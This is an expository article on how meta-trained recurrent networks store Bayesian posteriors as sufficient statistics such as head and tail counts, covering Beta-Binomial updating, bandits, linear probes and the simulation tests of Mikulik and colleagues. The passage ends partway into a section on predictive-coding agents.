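# How meta-trained agents store a posterior as counts, and how to test for it

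## Coin flips, bandits and agents trained across many tasks

Meta-training means training one neural network on many short tasks from a common distribution, so that it can adapt to a new task while its weights stay fixed. A recurrent network adapts through its memory state, a vector of activations that it passes from each time step to the next. Earlier observations can influence a later output only through that vector. On simple tasks, such as predicting the flips of a biased coin, meta-trained networks predict almost exactly as Bayesian statistics prescribes. The memory state must then serve the same function as the probability distribution in a Bayesian calculation, but the numbers in it need not look like probabilities.

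A coin of unknown bias has come up heads three times and tails once, and every bias was equally likely beforehand. A statistician can describe this with the counts, 3 and 1; with a distribution over the possible biases, Beta(4, 2); or with the probability that the next flip is heads, two thirds. A trained network that outputs two thirds might store any of these, or something else from which it can compute the same output. A researcher who looks only for a form the network doesn't use may conclude that it keeps no record of its uncertainty.

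### Two tasks

The coin task runs in short episodes. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), which compared trained recurrent networks with exact Bayesian calculations, used episodes of 20 flips. At the start of each episode, the environment draws the coin's bias θ, its probability of heads, from a fixed distribution. The agent never receives θ. Before each flip it outputs a probability for heads, then it observes the result. It is penalized by the log-loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1.

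The two-armed Bernoulli bandit replaces the coin with two levers, called arms ("Bernoulli" describes a yes-or-no outcome with a fixed probability). Each arm has its own hidden chance of giving a reward of 1, and otherwise gives 0. The agent pulls one arm per turn and sees only that arm's reward. Its score is the total reward, which Mikulik and colleagues discounted by a factor of 0.95 per turn. Here the agent's choices determine what evidence it gets, so a pull can be worth making for the information alone.

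### Prior, posterior and prediction

The environment draws the coin's bias θ from a distribution called the prior. After some flips, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior by multiplying the prior weight of each possible bias by the probability of the observed flips under that bias, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. The average of θ over the posterior is the posterior predictive, the probability of heads on the next flip given the flips so far.

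For coins the usual prior is a member of the Beta family. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a+b), and Beta(1, 1) is flat, which is the "every bias equally likely" of the example. A particular sequence with h heads and t tails has probability θ^h (1−θ)^t. Multiplying the two gives

θ^(a+h−1) (1−θ)^(b+t−1),

which is the shape of Beta(a+h, b+t). Learning about a coin therefore comes down to adding 1 to the first number after heads and 1 to the second after tails. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when, as here, the posterior stays in the same family and only a few numbers change. The order of the flips has dropped out, and the prior's a and b behave like flips counted in advance.

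With a flat prior, three heads and one tail give Beta(4, 2), whose mean is 2/3. The prior is the same in every episode, so anyone who knows it can convert the counts to the Beta parameters by adding 1 to each, or convert back by subtracting 1. The mean alone contains less information, because a single head gives Beta(2, 1), which has the same mean but updates differently. One more head moves the prediction to 5/7 after three heads and one tail, but to 3/4 after a single head. One more tail moves it to 4/7 and 1/2 respectively. An agent that stored only the mean could not update correctly in both cases.

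The mean does not show how much evidence supports it. *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, compares Beta(5, 5) with Beta(20, 20), which both have a mean of 0.5 but have standard deviations of 0.151 and 0.078. The mean is enough to predict the next coin flip, but not to update the prediction after seeing that flip. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) points out that in bandits with normally distributed rewards, the average reward does not determine even the distribution of the next reward; the agent also needs the number of pulls or the posterior variance.

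In the Bernoulli bandit, the same arithmetic runs separately for each arm, so the agent needs the success and failure counts of both. Suppose that two pulls remain, the priors are flat, and arm A has three successes and one failure while arm B has a single success. Each arm then has a 2/3 chance of giving a reward on the next pull. If the agent starts with B and then takes whichever arm looks better, its expected second reward is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.72. If it starts with A, the expected second reward is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.70. The Bayes-optimal agent, which has the best expected score over the whole distribution of tasks, therefore pulls B, the arm with fewer past pulls. Over 20 turns there are too many branches for this kind of calculation, so Mikulik and colleagues used Gittins indices, which are precomputed scores that rank the arms by their counts.

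### Meta-training, step by step

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out both the training procedure and the argument that it leads to Bayesian behaviour. Their network is a function f that takes the last observation x and the last memory state m, and returns a prediction π together with a new memory state:

(πₜ, mₜ) = f(xₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁).

For the coin task, training repeats this loop:

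1. Draw a task, which here means sampling a bias θ from the prior.
2. Reset the memory state to a fixed starting vector, so that nothing carries over from the previous coin.
3. Roll out the episode. At each step the network predicts, the environment flips the coin, and the flip becomes the next input.
4. Sum the log-loss over the steps of the episode, and over a batch of episodes with different coins.
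5. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the sum.

The weights are fixed after training, and a new coin requires only the reset and the rollout. The loop uses the bias only to generate flips, never as an input or as a term in the loss.

A bandit agent needs a different score because it is never told the correct action and its own policy affects the data it sees. In Ortega and colleagues' template, the network estimates each action's future reward, and training gradually shifts it from choosing at random towards choosing the action with the highest estimate. Mikulik and colleagues used a policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the action probabilities to increase return.

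### Why the result is Bayesian

Consider all the training episodes that open with heads, heads, tails, heads. Many different coins produced them. The network starts each one from the same memory state and receives the same inputs, so it must output the same probability q for the fifth flip in all of them. Coins with a high bias produce this opening more often than coins with a low one, and they are over-represented in the group in exactly the proportion that Bayes' rule gives. Across the group, then, the fifth flip is heads two thirds of the time. The average loss on that flip is

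−(2/3) log q − (1/3) log(1−q),

and setting the derivative to zero gives q = 2/3. The same reasoning applies to every other history, with that history's posterior predictive in place of two thirds. Ortega and colleagues describe the training data as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule: the sampling does the averaging over biases, and the network only has to fit the outcome.

In general, any predictor's expected log-loss over whole sequences equals that of the Bayesian predictor plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*). This divergence measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) traces the underlying theorem to Aitchison in 1975. *In-Context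 Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits expected squared error the same way, into the squared distance from the Bayesian prediction and a remainder that no choice of weights can change.

All of this holds on average but can fail on a single sequence. For heads, heads, tails, heads, the Bayesian predictor gives the four outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5, so its total loss is log 20, about 3.00. A predictor that always outputs one half does better, with a loss of log 16, about 2.77. Averaged over coins drawn from the flat prior, the Bayesian predictor's total loss on four flips is 2.52, while the constant predictor's is still 2.77.

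The argument also requires that the network can represent the optimal predictor, that training reaches it, and that there is enough data. Too little memory is the most obvious way to fail the first condition. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the recurrent memory with a short window of recent steps, performance dropped sharply. Binz and colleagues worry less about representation, since a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, but they know of no theorem guaranteeing that training finds the optimum. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that it does "very strong". *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) notes that the log-loss on a finite set of training sequences is lowest for a predictor that reproduces the frequencies in that set, which match the true ones only if the set is large. Even a well-trained network may go wrong on inputs that training did not cover,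 such as longer episodes.

The theory predicts Bayesian outputs, but a tester still has to compare the network's outputs with the exact Bayesian ones before asking how its memory produces them. For the coin, the tester compares probabilities. For the bandit, comparing rewards is better because two optimal agents may choose different arms.

### What this requires of the memory state

Suppose a network meets the conditions. If two histories leave it in the same memory state, it will make the same predictions for every continuation. A history of one head and a history of three heads and one tail require different predictions after the next flip, so an optimal network must keep them in separate states. In general, its memory state must be a sufficient statistic, a summary of the observations that keeps everything relevant to future predictions. Ortega and colleagues picture the trained network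 as a state machine in which each flip moves it from one memory state to another and each state determines a prediction.

Sufficiency doesn't determine the form of the summary. Suppose an optimal network stores memory vectors m, and let g be any invertible map on them. A second network that stores g(m) instead, and undoes g before each calculation, makes the same predictions and so has the same loss. The memory could therefore hold counts, the mean together with the number of flips, or other coordinates for the same posterior, and no term in the training objective rewards counts over the other forms. The architecture and the optimiser may still make one form more likely. Counts, for example, suit a recurrent network because updating them takes only an addition.

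The training objective also has no term that penalizes surplus information. The minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest summary that still suffices, and for a coin it has very few values. After 20 flips there are 21 possible pairs of counts, compared with 1,048,576 possible sequences. But a network that gave every sequence its own memory state could still predict perfectly. Ortega and colleagues stress that the objective does not enforce minimality, and that different random starting weights can lead to different state machines. Mikulik and colleagues give the example of heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, which put the exact Bayesian agent in the same state but may put a trained recurrent network in two different ones.

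The counts should therefore be recoverable from the memory state of a near-optimal network, though they may be stored in a transformed form and mixed with information about the order of the flips.

### Probes and R²

The usual instrument for recovering them is a probe, a small model that a researcher fits to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) gave the technique its name and kept the two models apart: fitting the probe leaves the network's own weights alone. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum plus a constant,

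ŷ = w·m + c,

where m is the memory state and ŷ is the estimate of, say, the number of heads so far. The researcher runs the network on many episodes, records the memory states and the true head counts, fits w and c on some of the episodes and scores the probe on the rest.

The score is normally R², the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of the true values).

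A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. On new episodes a bad probe can fall below 0.

The same error can give a high or low R², because R² divides the mean squared error by the variance of the head count. Under a flat prior, every head count from 0 to 20 is equally likely after 20 flips, so the variance is 36.7. A probe with a mean squared error of 1, which is typically off by about one head, then has an R² of 0.97. After four flips the variance is only 2, and the same error gives an R² of 0.50. An R² pooled over whole episodes can therefore be high even if the probe regularly confuses three heads and one tail with two of each, so R² is best reported separately for each number of flips.

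According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, high probe accuracy indicates that the information is present in the activations, but low accuracy can mean either that it is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. A linear probe may well be too simple here, because two thirds is a ratio of counts and a linear probe cannot divide. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that probes are mainly useful to someone who already expects particular properties to matter for the task.

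For coins and bandits, the tester can first derive mathematically what an optimal agent has to remember, then probe the memory state for that information in more than one form. If the counts can be decoded, the tester converts them into a posterior using the known prior and compares it with the exact posterior. Finally, the tester checks whether training put the counts in the memory state and whether the network's output depends on them.

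## Working out what an optimal agent must remember

Before examining any network, a tester can work out what an optimal coin predictor has to remember. The tester starts from the probability of each possible history and works out which histories lead to the same posterior.

### Why only the counts matter

If a coin lands heads with probability θ, a sequence of h heads and t tails has probability θ^h (1−θ)^t in any order. As a function of θ, this probability is the likelihood, and nothing else about the flips enters Bayes' rule. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both have the likelihood θ²(1−θ), so they give the same posterior under any prior, which is Beta(3, 2) if the prior is flat.

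If two sequences have different counts, (h, t) and (h′, t′), the ratio of their likelihoods is θ^(h−h′) (1−θ)^(t−t′). This ratio changes with θ, so under a flat prior the two posteriors differ. Two histories therefore have the same posterior exactly when they have the same counts, so the counts are a minimal sufficient statistic for the task.

*Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, traces the idea to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1922 called a statistic sufficient if no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the unknown parameter θ. The notes also give the usual way to check for sufficiency, the factorization theorem. A statistic T is sufficient exactly when the likelihood splits into two factors, one that involves the data only through T and one that does not involve θ. For the coin, the first factor is θ^h (1−θ)^t and the second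 is 1.

The notes list the number of heads alone as sufficient for a coin, because a statistician usually knows the sample size in advance. A recurrent agent has no outside record of how many flips it has seen, so its memory must also store that number unless the input includes a clock.

Fisher's definition concerns the parameter. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets beside it a definition that concerns prediction: a summary S is predictively sufficient if

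P(next observation | whole history) = P(next observation | S).

The posterior mean satisfies this equation, although it is not enough for the updates that a recurrent agent has to make afterwards.

### The lattice of states

Ortega and colleagues draw the optimal coin predictor as a lattice whose states are pairs of counts, (heads, tails). The agent starts each episode at (0, 0). In the grid below, a head moves it one cell to the right and a tail moves it one cell down. Each entry is the optimal probability of heads on the next flip under a flat prior, (heads + 1)/(flips + 2).

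| | 0 heads | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 tails** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 5/6 |
| **1 tail** | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 5/7 |
| **2 tails** | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 4/7 | 5/8 |
| **3 tails** | 1/5 | 1/3 | 3/7 | 1/2 | 5/9 |

The sequences heads-tails and tails-heads reach the cell (1, 1) by different routes. Four routes lead to (3, 1), one for each possible position of the single tail. Ortega and colleagues attribute the lattice's shape to exchangeability, which means that reordering a sequence doesn't change its probability. Where two arrows enter the same state, the agent can use one set of computations for both histories and everything that may follow them. For an episode of 20 flips, the lattice has 231 cells.

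The entry 2/3 appears at both (1, 0) and (3, 1), which remain separate states because their neighbours differ.

### Coordinates for the same posterior

The pair (heads, tails) is one way of labelling the states. Under a general prior Beta(a, b), the posterior after h heads and t tails has parameters α = a + h and β = b + t. The number of flips is n = h + t, and the Beta total, which includes the prior's contribution, is N = α + β. The table gives six descriptions of the same posterior. Its last column shows their values for 3 heads and 1 tail under a flat prior, where a = b = 1.

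| Coordinates | From the counts | Back to the counts | At (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts (h, t) | – | – | (3, 1) |
| Heads and flips (h, n) | n = h + t | t = n − h | (3, 4) |
| Beta parameters (α, β) | α = a + h, β = b + t | h = α − a, t = β − b | (4, 2) |
| Mean and Beta total (m, N) | N = a + b + h + t, m = (a + h)/N | h = mN − a, t = (1 − m)N − b | (2/3, 6) |
| Mean and variance (m, v) | m as above, v = m(1 − m)/(N + 1) | N = m(1 − m)/v − 1, then as for (m, N) | (2/3, 2/63) |
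| Density at a grid of biases θᵢ | proportional to θᵢ^(α−1) (1 − θᵢ)^(β−1) | α and β from ratios of densities, then subtract a and b | 0.23, 1.25, 2.11 at biases 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 |

We can recover the counts from the mean m and variance v of a Beta distribution by solving v = m(1 − m)/(N + 1) for N, where N = α + β. For Beta(4, 2), m(1 − m) is 2/9 and v is 2/63. Their ratio is 7, so N is 6. Multiplying N by the mean gives α = 4, which leaves β = 2. Subtracting the prior's 1 and 1 gives three heads and one tail.

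Recovering α and β from the grid takes a little more work, but three values are enough. The density of Beta(4, 2) is 20θ³(1 − θ), and taking ratios of its values cancels the constant 20. The density at 3/4 divided by the density at 1/4 equals 3^(α−β). Here that ratio is 9, so α − β = 2. The squared density at 1/2 divided by the product of the densities at 1/4 and 3/4 equals (4/3)^(α+β−2). Here it is 256/81, which is (4/3)⁴, so α + β = 6. A grid of a hundred biases gives a hundred numbers, but they still depend only on α and β. Accurate averages still need a finer grid, because the three values above, rescaled into weights, give a mean of 0.63 instead of 0.67.

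Each description has its own update rule. Counts and Beta parameters change by adding 1 to one of the two numbers. In the mean-and-total form, a flip x (1 for heads, 0 for tails) adds 1 to N and moves the mean by (x − m)/(N + 1), using the old values of m and N. A head at (3, 1) moves the mean by (1/3)/7, or 1/21, from 2/3 to 5/7. *Bayesian Goodness of Fit Tests* (2018) uses this form for a wide class of distributions, with a prior sample size n₀ and a prior mean x₀. After n observations with average x̄, the new total is n₀ + n and the new mean is

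n₀/(n₀ + n) · x₀ + n/(n₀ + n) · x̄.

For three heads and one tail under a flat prior, that is 2/6 × 1/2 + 4/6 × 3/4, which is again 2/3.

Two predictions also form a complete description. Let m be the current probability of heads and m′ the probability after one more head. Then

N = (1 − m′)/(m′ − m).

With m = 2/3 and m′ = 5/7 the formula gives 6, and with m = 2/3 and m′ = 3/4 it gives 3. A tester can therefore work out the Beta total that a network's behaviour implies from its outputs alone, by running it again with one more head added to the sequence of flips. This works only if the outputs follow the Beta rule closely, because the formula's denominator is small and shrinks as flips accumulate.

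Every conversion in the table is invertible, but those that involve division are hard for a linear probe.

### What the prediction alone leaves out

The counts cannot be recovered from the posterior mean alone. Under a flat prior, the probability of heads on the next flip is 2/3 whenever the counts of heads and tails, (h, t), satisfy h = 2t + 1. Seven states in an episode of 20 flips meet this condition, from (1, 0) to (13, 6). Across them, the standard deviation of the posterior falls from 0.24 at (1, 0) to 0.18 at (3, 1) and 0.10 at (13, 6).

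The mean and the number of flips together determine the numbers of heads and tails, so a memory that held only the current prediction and the number of flips would be sufficient. The variance alone is insufficient for a different reason, because (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same variance but means on opposite sides of 1/2.

A summary is either sufficient or not, but an insufficient one may add very little loss. Chedid splits a predictor's excess log-loss into a part due to information missing from the summary and a part due to poor use of the summary. The same calculation gives the excess loss from confusing (3, 1) with (1, 0). If the two states occur equally often and the agent makes the best single prediction for both, confusing them adds about 0.0008 to the loss on the flip after a head and 0.0026 on the flip after a tail, compared with a typical loss of around 0.6 per flip. Training therefore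 gives a network only a weak signal to separate the two states, and a network with a nearly optimal score may still represent its confidence imprecisely.

### Two possible coins

Sometimes the counts hold more than the posterior does. In an example that Chedid works through, every coin has a bias of either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal prior probability. After h heads and t tails, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are

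(0.8^h × 0.2^t)/(0.2^h × 0.8^t) = 4^(h−t).

The posterior depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, s = h − t. The 0.8 coin has posterior probability 4^s/(1 + 4^s), and the probability of heads on the next flip is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by the coins' posterior probabilities. For example, a sequence of two heads and a tail has probability 0.128 under the 0.8 coin and 0.032 under the 0.2 coin. The posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is therefore 0.8, and the next flip is heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

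A single head also gives s = 1, so the prediction is again 0.68, and later predictions also match if the same flips follow. The optimal agent can therefore be in the same state after one head as after two heads and a tail. The lattice collapses to a line on which a head moves the agent one step up and a tail moves it one step down. Over 20 flips, the line has 41 positions, while the lattice has 231 cells.

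At (3, 1) the difference is 2, so the posterior on the 0.8 coin is 16/17 and the prediction is 13/17, or about 0.76. The state (2, 0) has the same difference, so it is now equivalent to (3, 1), although under a flat prior the two states give predictions of 3/4 and 2/3. The states (1, 0) and (3, 1) give the same prediction for the next flip under a flat prior, but different predictions here. *Sufficiency and Estimation* gives the general rule that when only two distributions are possible, the ratio of their likelihoods is a sufficient statistic.

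If a tester can decode both counts from a network trained on this task, the network retains more than the task requires. The tester has to compare memory states from different points in the episode. At a fixed number of flips n, the difference between heads and tails is 2h − n, which determines the number of heads h, so a network that stores only the difference looks the same as one that stores both counts.

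The cancellation also depends on the symmetry of 0.8 and 0.2. With biases of 0.8 and 0.3, each head adds 0.98 to the log-odds and each tail subtracts 1.25. No two pairs of counts then give exactly the same posterior, so the counts can in principle be recovered from it. But some pairs give nearly the same posterior. Nine heads and seven tails give the 0.8 coin a posterior probability of 0.51, compared with 0.50 before any flips, and a noisy memory or a simple probe could easily fail to distinguish the two cases.

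### Where the prior sits

The counts are sufficient under every prior, because the likelihood depends on the data only through them, but how much of them an optimal agent must remember depends on the prior. With a flat prior it needs both counts, and with the symmetric pair of coins it needs only their difference. If every coin in training had a bias of 0.7, it would not need to remember anything about the flips.

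The counts also leave out the prior, so they do not determine a posterior on their own. Under a flat prior, three heads and one tail give a posterior of Beta(4, 2) and a predicted probability of heads of 0.67. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026), which compares a small transformer's implied beliefs with exact posteriors, uses the flat prior. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) uses Beta(1/2, 1/2), which favours strongly biased coins, and the same four flips then give Beta(3.5, 1.5) and a prediction of 0.70. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks on both of these priors and on Beta(1, 5), which favours tails. Under Beta(1, 5), the same flips give Beta(4, 6) and a prediction of 0.40.

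An agent can keep the prior in its starting state or in its readout, the step that turns a state into a prediction. The exact Bayesian agent of Mikulik and colleagues keeps it in the starting state. Its memory is a pair of numbers (α, β) that begins at (a, b), each flip adds 1 to one of them, and the output is α/(α + β). The lattice of Ortega and colleagues keeps the prior in the readout, so it begins at (0, 0) under every prior. With a flat prior, the readout adds 1 to the number of heads and 2 to the number of flips, then divides the first sum by the second.

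The two designs behave identically, and their memories differ only by a constant. A linear probe's constant term absorbs this difference, so the probe recovers the counts and the Beta parameters equally well and can't show where the prior is stored. A trained network could store the prior in its starting state, in its readout weights, or partly in each, because both stay the same across episodes.

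The counts therefore determine the posterior only when the prior is known, so a tester who decodes (3, 1) needs to know the distribution that the training coins were drawn from. The network may have learned a slightly different prior, and the tester can check this from its predictions. Before the first flip, a network should predict 1/2 whether it has learned Beta(1, 1) or Beta(1/2, 1/2). After one head, it should predict 2/3 for Beta(1, 1) and 3/4 for Beta(1/2, 1/2). Applied to each pair of predictions, the formula for N gives 2 and 1 respectively, the correct values of a + b. The transformer in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* receives a start marker before the first flip, so it can output a prediction based on the prior alone.

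### Four counts for the bandit

In the two-armed Bernoulli bandit, a history is a list of arms pulled and rewards received. Its probability is a product of two kinds of terms, the probabilities of the agent's choices and the probabilities of the rewards. The agent chooses on the basis of what it has seen, without access to the hidden biases θ₁ and θ₂. Its choice probabilities therefore do not involve the biases, and they cancel when Bayes' rule rescales the posterior. What remains is

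θ₁^(s₁) (1 − θ₁)^(f₁) × θ₂^(s₂) (1 − θ₂)^(f₂),

where s and f are the successes and failures on each arm. If the prior treats the arms as independent, each arm has its own Beta posterior, and the agent can update one without touching the other.

Four numbers are also enough for choosing well. Mikulik and colleagues define the value of pulling arm k by a recursion:

Q(k) = Σᵣ P(r | αₖ, βₖ) × [r + γ × (value of the best next pull)].

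Here r is the reward, 0 or 1, and γ is the discount factor. The recursion computes the value of the best next pull in the same way, after adding r to αₖ and 1 − r to βₖ. Its only inputs are the four Beta parameters and the number of turns left. In an episode of known length, the four counts also determine the number of turns left, because they sum to the number of pulls so far.

The coin's two-dimensional lattice becomes four-dimensional, and each pull moves the agent one step along one axis. After 20 pulls there are 1,771 possible sets of counts, compared with about 1.1 trillion histories. The prior matters here as it did for the coin. In one of Mikulik and colleagues' bandits, the arms have different priors, Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2). After one success and one failure on each arm, the counts are equal, but the first arm is better because its posterior is Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6,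 while the second arm's is Beta(2, 3), with a mean of 0.4.

Unlike a predictor, a bandit agent does not always need the full posterior, because many posteriors lead to the same choice of arm. With one pull left, the agent needs only to identify the arm with the higher posterior mean, so an optimal network could have discarded the counts by then. If a probe fails to find all four counts in the last steps of an episode, that is therefore weak evidence against Bayes-optimal behaviour. Earlier in the episode, the counts affect more of the remaining decisions.

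### Other kinds of observations

Mikulik and colleagues also trained predictors on rolls of a three-sided die and on normally and exponentially distributed numbers. Each of these distributions has a conjugate prior and a short update rule. In the table, x is the latest observation, and precision is one divided by the variance.

| Observation | Prior | Update | Next observation | What the data contribute |
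|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, x = 1 or 0 | Beta(α, β) | add x to α and 1 − x to β | heads with probability α/(α + β) | number of heads, number of tails |
| Three-sided die | Dirichlet(α₁, α₂, α₃) | add 1 to the α of the side that came up | side i with probability αᵢ/(α₁ + α₂ + α₃) | three counts |
| Normal, unknown mean, known precision τ | Normal with mean m and precision p | m becomes (pm + τx)/(p + τ), then p becomes p + τ | Normal with mean m and variance 1/p + 1/τ | number of observations, their sum |
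| Exponential, unknown rate | Gamma(α, β) | add 1 to α and x to β | Lomax(α, β) | number of observations, their sum |

The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta to more than two outcomes. The Gamma distribution describes an unknown positive rate, and averaging exponential distributions over a Gamma-distributed rate gives the Lomax distribution, which has a heavier tail than an exponential.

The rule for the normal mean is the only one in the table that does not simply add, but it becomes additive when written in terms of the product pm and the precision p. At each step, pm grows by τx and p grows by τ. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and precision 1, τ is 1, and the observations are 2 and then 0. The product goes from 0 to 2 and stays there, the precision goes from 1 to 3, and the posterior mean is 2/3. Observing 0 first gives the same result. For a Gaussian task, then, a tester should look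 for a running sum and a number of observations, or for the posterior mean and precision, rather than tallies of successes and failures.

### The theorem behind short summaries

All four cases have a summary whose length stays fixed while the data grow. They share this property because they belong to the exponential families, the distributions that one can write as

p(x | θ) = k(x) × exp(f(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ),

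where g(x) is a list of numbers of fixed length and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Multiplying the probabilities of n independent observations adds up their g(x) terms. The sum of g(x), together with n, is then all that the posterior needs. For a coin, g(x) is x itself, and its sum is the number of heads.

The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem adds the converse. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) states that exponential families are exactly the distributions whose sufficient statistics do not grow in dimension with the amount of data. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Georges Darmois published a version in French in 1935. Pitman and Koopman published theirs about a year later, Koopman's in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic* (1936).

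The converse holds only if the range of possible observations does not depend on the unknown parameter. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* points out that Jeffreys left out this condition. Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown upper limit violate it. After seeing 0.3, 1.7 and 0.9, an agent needs to remember only the largest value, 1.7, and the number of observations, although these distributions do not form an exponential family.

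The converse is less informative for coins and dice. *Operations for Learning with Graphical Models* notes that any distribution over finitely many values can take the exponential form, so the theorem matters mainly for continuous or integer observations. For these, it implies that some tasks have no compact summary for a tester to look for. If the observations are real numbers from a completely unknown distribution, the general-purpose summary in *Sufficiency and Estimation* is the sorted list of all the observations, which grows with each new one. A recurrent network has a fixed-size memory, so it would have to approximate this list. The theorem also assumes that the observations are independent given a fixed parameter, so it doesn't apply to tasks with a changing hidden state.

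Finally, the theorem's dimension count assumes that the summary varies smoothly with the data. Without that assumption, a single number can hold a whole history, for example with each flip stored as one binary digit. A 32-bit activation has 24 bits of precision, enough to store all 20 flips of an episode in order.

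## What recurrent agents have been found to store

Ortega and colleagues trained a small network of 20 LSTM cells on coin flips and looked for the lattice of counts in its memory. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network in which each cell carries two numbers from step to step, a cell value and a hidden value computed from it. They trained the network on 1,000 batches of 100 episodes, with a new coin flipped 10 times in each episode. They then projected the memory states onto their first two principal components, the two directions along which the states varied most.

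The resulting plot closely resembles the lattice. An episode of up to 10 flips can produce 2,047 different sequences but only 66 pairs of counts, so the resemblance suggests that sequences with the same counts end at nearly the same point in the plot.

This comparison is visual and covers a single network. The projection keeps only two directions of the memory, and the others could contain information about the order of the flips. Plotting the posterior mean against the Beta total would also show the same states and connections, but on a bent grid. The picture is therefore fair evidence of which histories the network treats alike, but much weaker evidence of which numbers it stores for them.

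### The simulation test

Mikulik and colleagues replaced the visual comparison with a measurement and applied it to 14 tasks. Ten were prediction tasks, of which three used coins, three used three-sided dice, two used exponentially distributed numbers and two used normally distributed numbers. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with yes-or-no rewards and two with normally distributed rewards. The prediction networks had 32 LSTM cells and the bandit networks had 256, so their memory states contained 64 and 512 numbers respectively. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task, each from different random starting weights.

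These memories were far larger than the tasks required. In principle, three cells would be enough for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks took longer to train and converged less steadily. The trained networks' outputs were almost indistinguishable from those of the exact Bayesian agents, but this left open whether the two kinds of agent also worked alike internally.

To answer it, Mikulik and colleagues treated both agents as state machines and borrowed the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ turns states of N into states of M and meets two conditions:

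- For any sequence of inputs, applying φ to the successive states of N gives the successive states of M.
- For any state s of N, machine M gives the same output from φ(s) as N gives from s.

The two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

Suppose N is a coin predictor that stores the whole sequence, and M is the lattice. Counting the heads and tails maps any state of N to a state of M, so M simulates N. N doesn't simulate M, although both predict perfectly. The sequences heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads all lead to the state (2, 1) in M but to three separate states in N, so φ would have to map (2, 1) to all three, which no function can do. A sufficient memory can always be mapped to the counts, but the counts can be mapped back to the memory only if it holds nothing more than the counts.

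For trained networks the match can only be approximate, and the test runs as follows:

1. Give both agents the same inputs. In the bandits, the trained network chooses the arms, and the Bayesian agent receives the same choices and rewards.
2. Project the network's memory onto as many principal components as the Bayesian state has numbers, which is between two and four, and rescale each component to the same variance.
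3. Fit a small neural network with three hidden layers that maps one agent's states to the other's, and fit another for the reverse direction. Use 500 episodes for fitting and 500 new ones for scoring.
4. Measure the state error, which is the mean squared error between the mapped states and the actual ones.
5. Measure the output error. Place the mapped state in the other agent, compute the output from there and compare it with the first agent's output. For predictions the comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for bandits the difference in reward.

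Step 2 discards little of the memory's variance. After training, the retained components accounted for 92% to 96% of it in the coin tasks, and for 96% and 97% in the two Bernoulli bandits. The lowest figure for any task was 88%.

### A good match in one direction

When Mikulik and colleagues mapped the networks' states to the Bayesian ones, the state and output errors were both low, so the Bayesian agent simulates the trained networks well. In the reverse direction, the state error was low in almost all tasks, but the output error was not negligible. They suspect that the networks' sufficient statistics were not minimal, as with the predictor that remembers whole sequences.

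Suppose a network stores the three orders of two heads and one tail at three slightly different points. The three orders are equally likely, so the map with the lowest squared error sends (2, 1) to the average of the three points. The network's state may never have reached that average during training, and its output from there may be wrong even though its output from each of the three points is right.

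The procedure may add to the error. To place a Bayesian state in a network, Mikulik and colleagues use the map to set the retained components and set all the others to their average values. If the network's output depends on some of the discarded 3% to 12% of the variance, the output error would rise even where the counts and the memory matched closely. The test can't separate this effect from surplus memory.

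The output error also covers only the output computed directly from the mapped state. Under a flat prior, seeing one head leads to the same prediction as seeing three heads and one tail, so a map that confused these two states would produce no output error. Only the state error would detect the confusion. But untrained networks often had low state errors too, so a low state error is not sufficient evidence by itself.

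### Training the memory to predict

If a network's memory holds more than the posterior, a different training objective might reduce the excess. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing two kinds of agent. The standard agent learned from reward alone. In the predictive agent, the memory learned to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate network learned from reward how to act on the memory's output.

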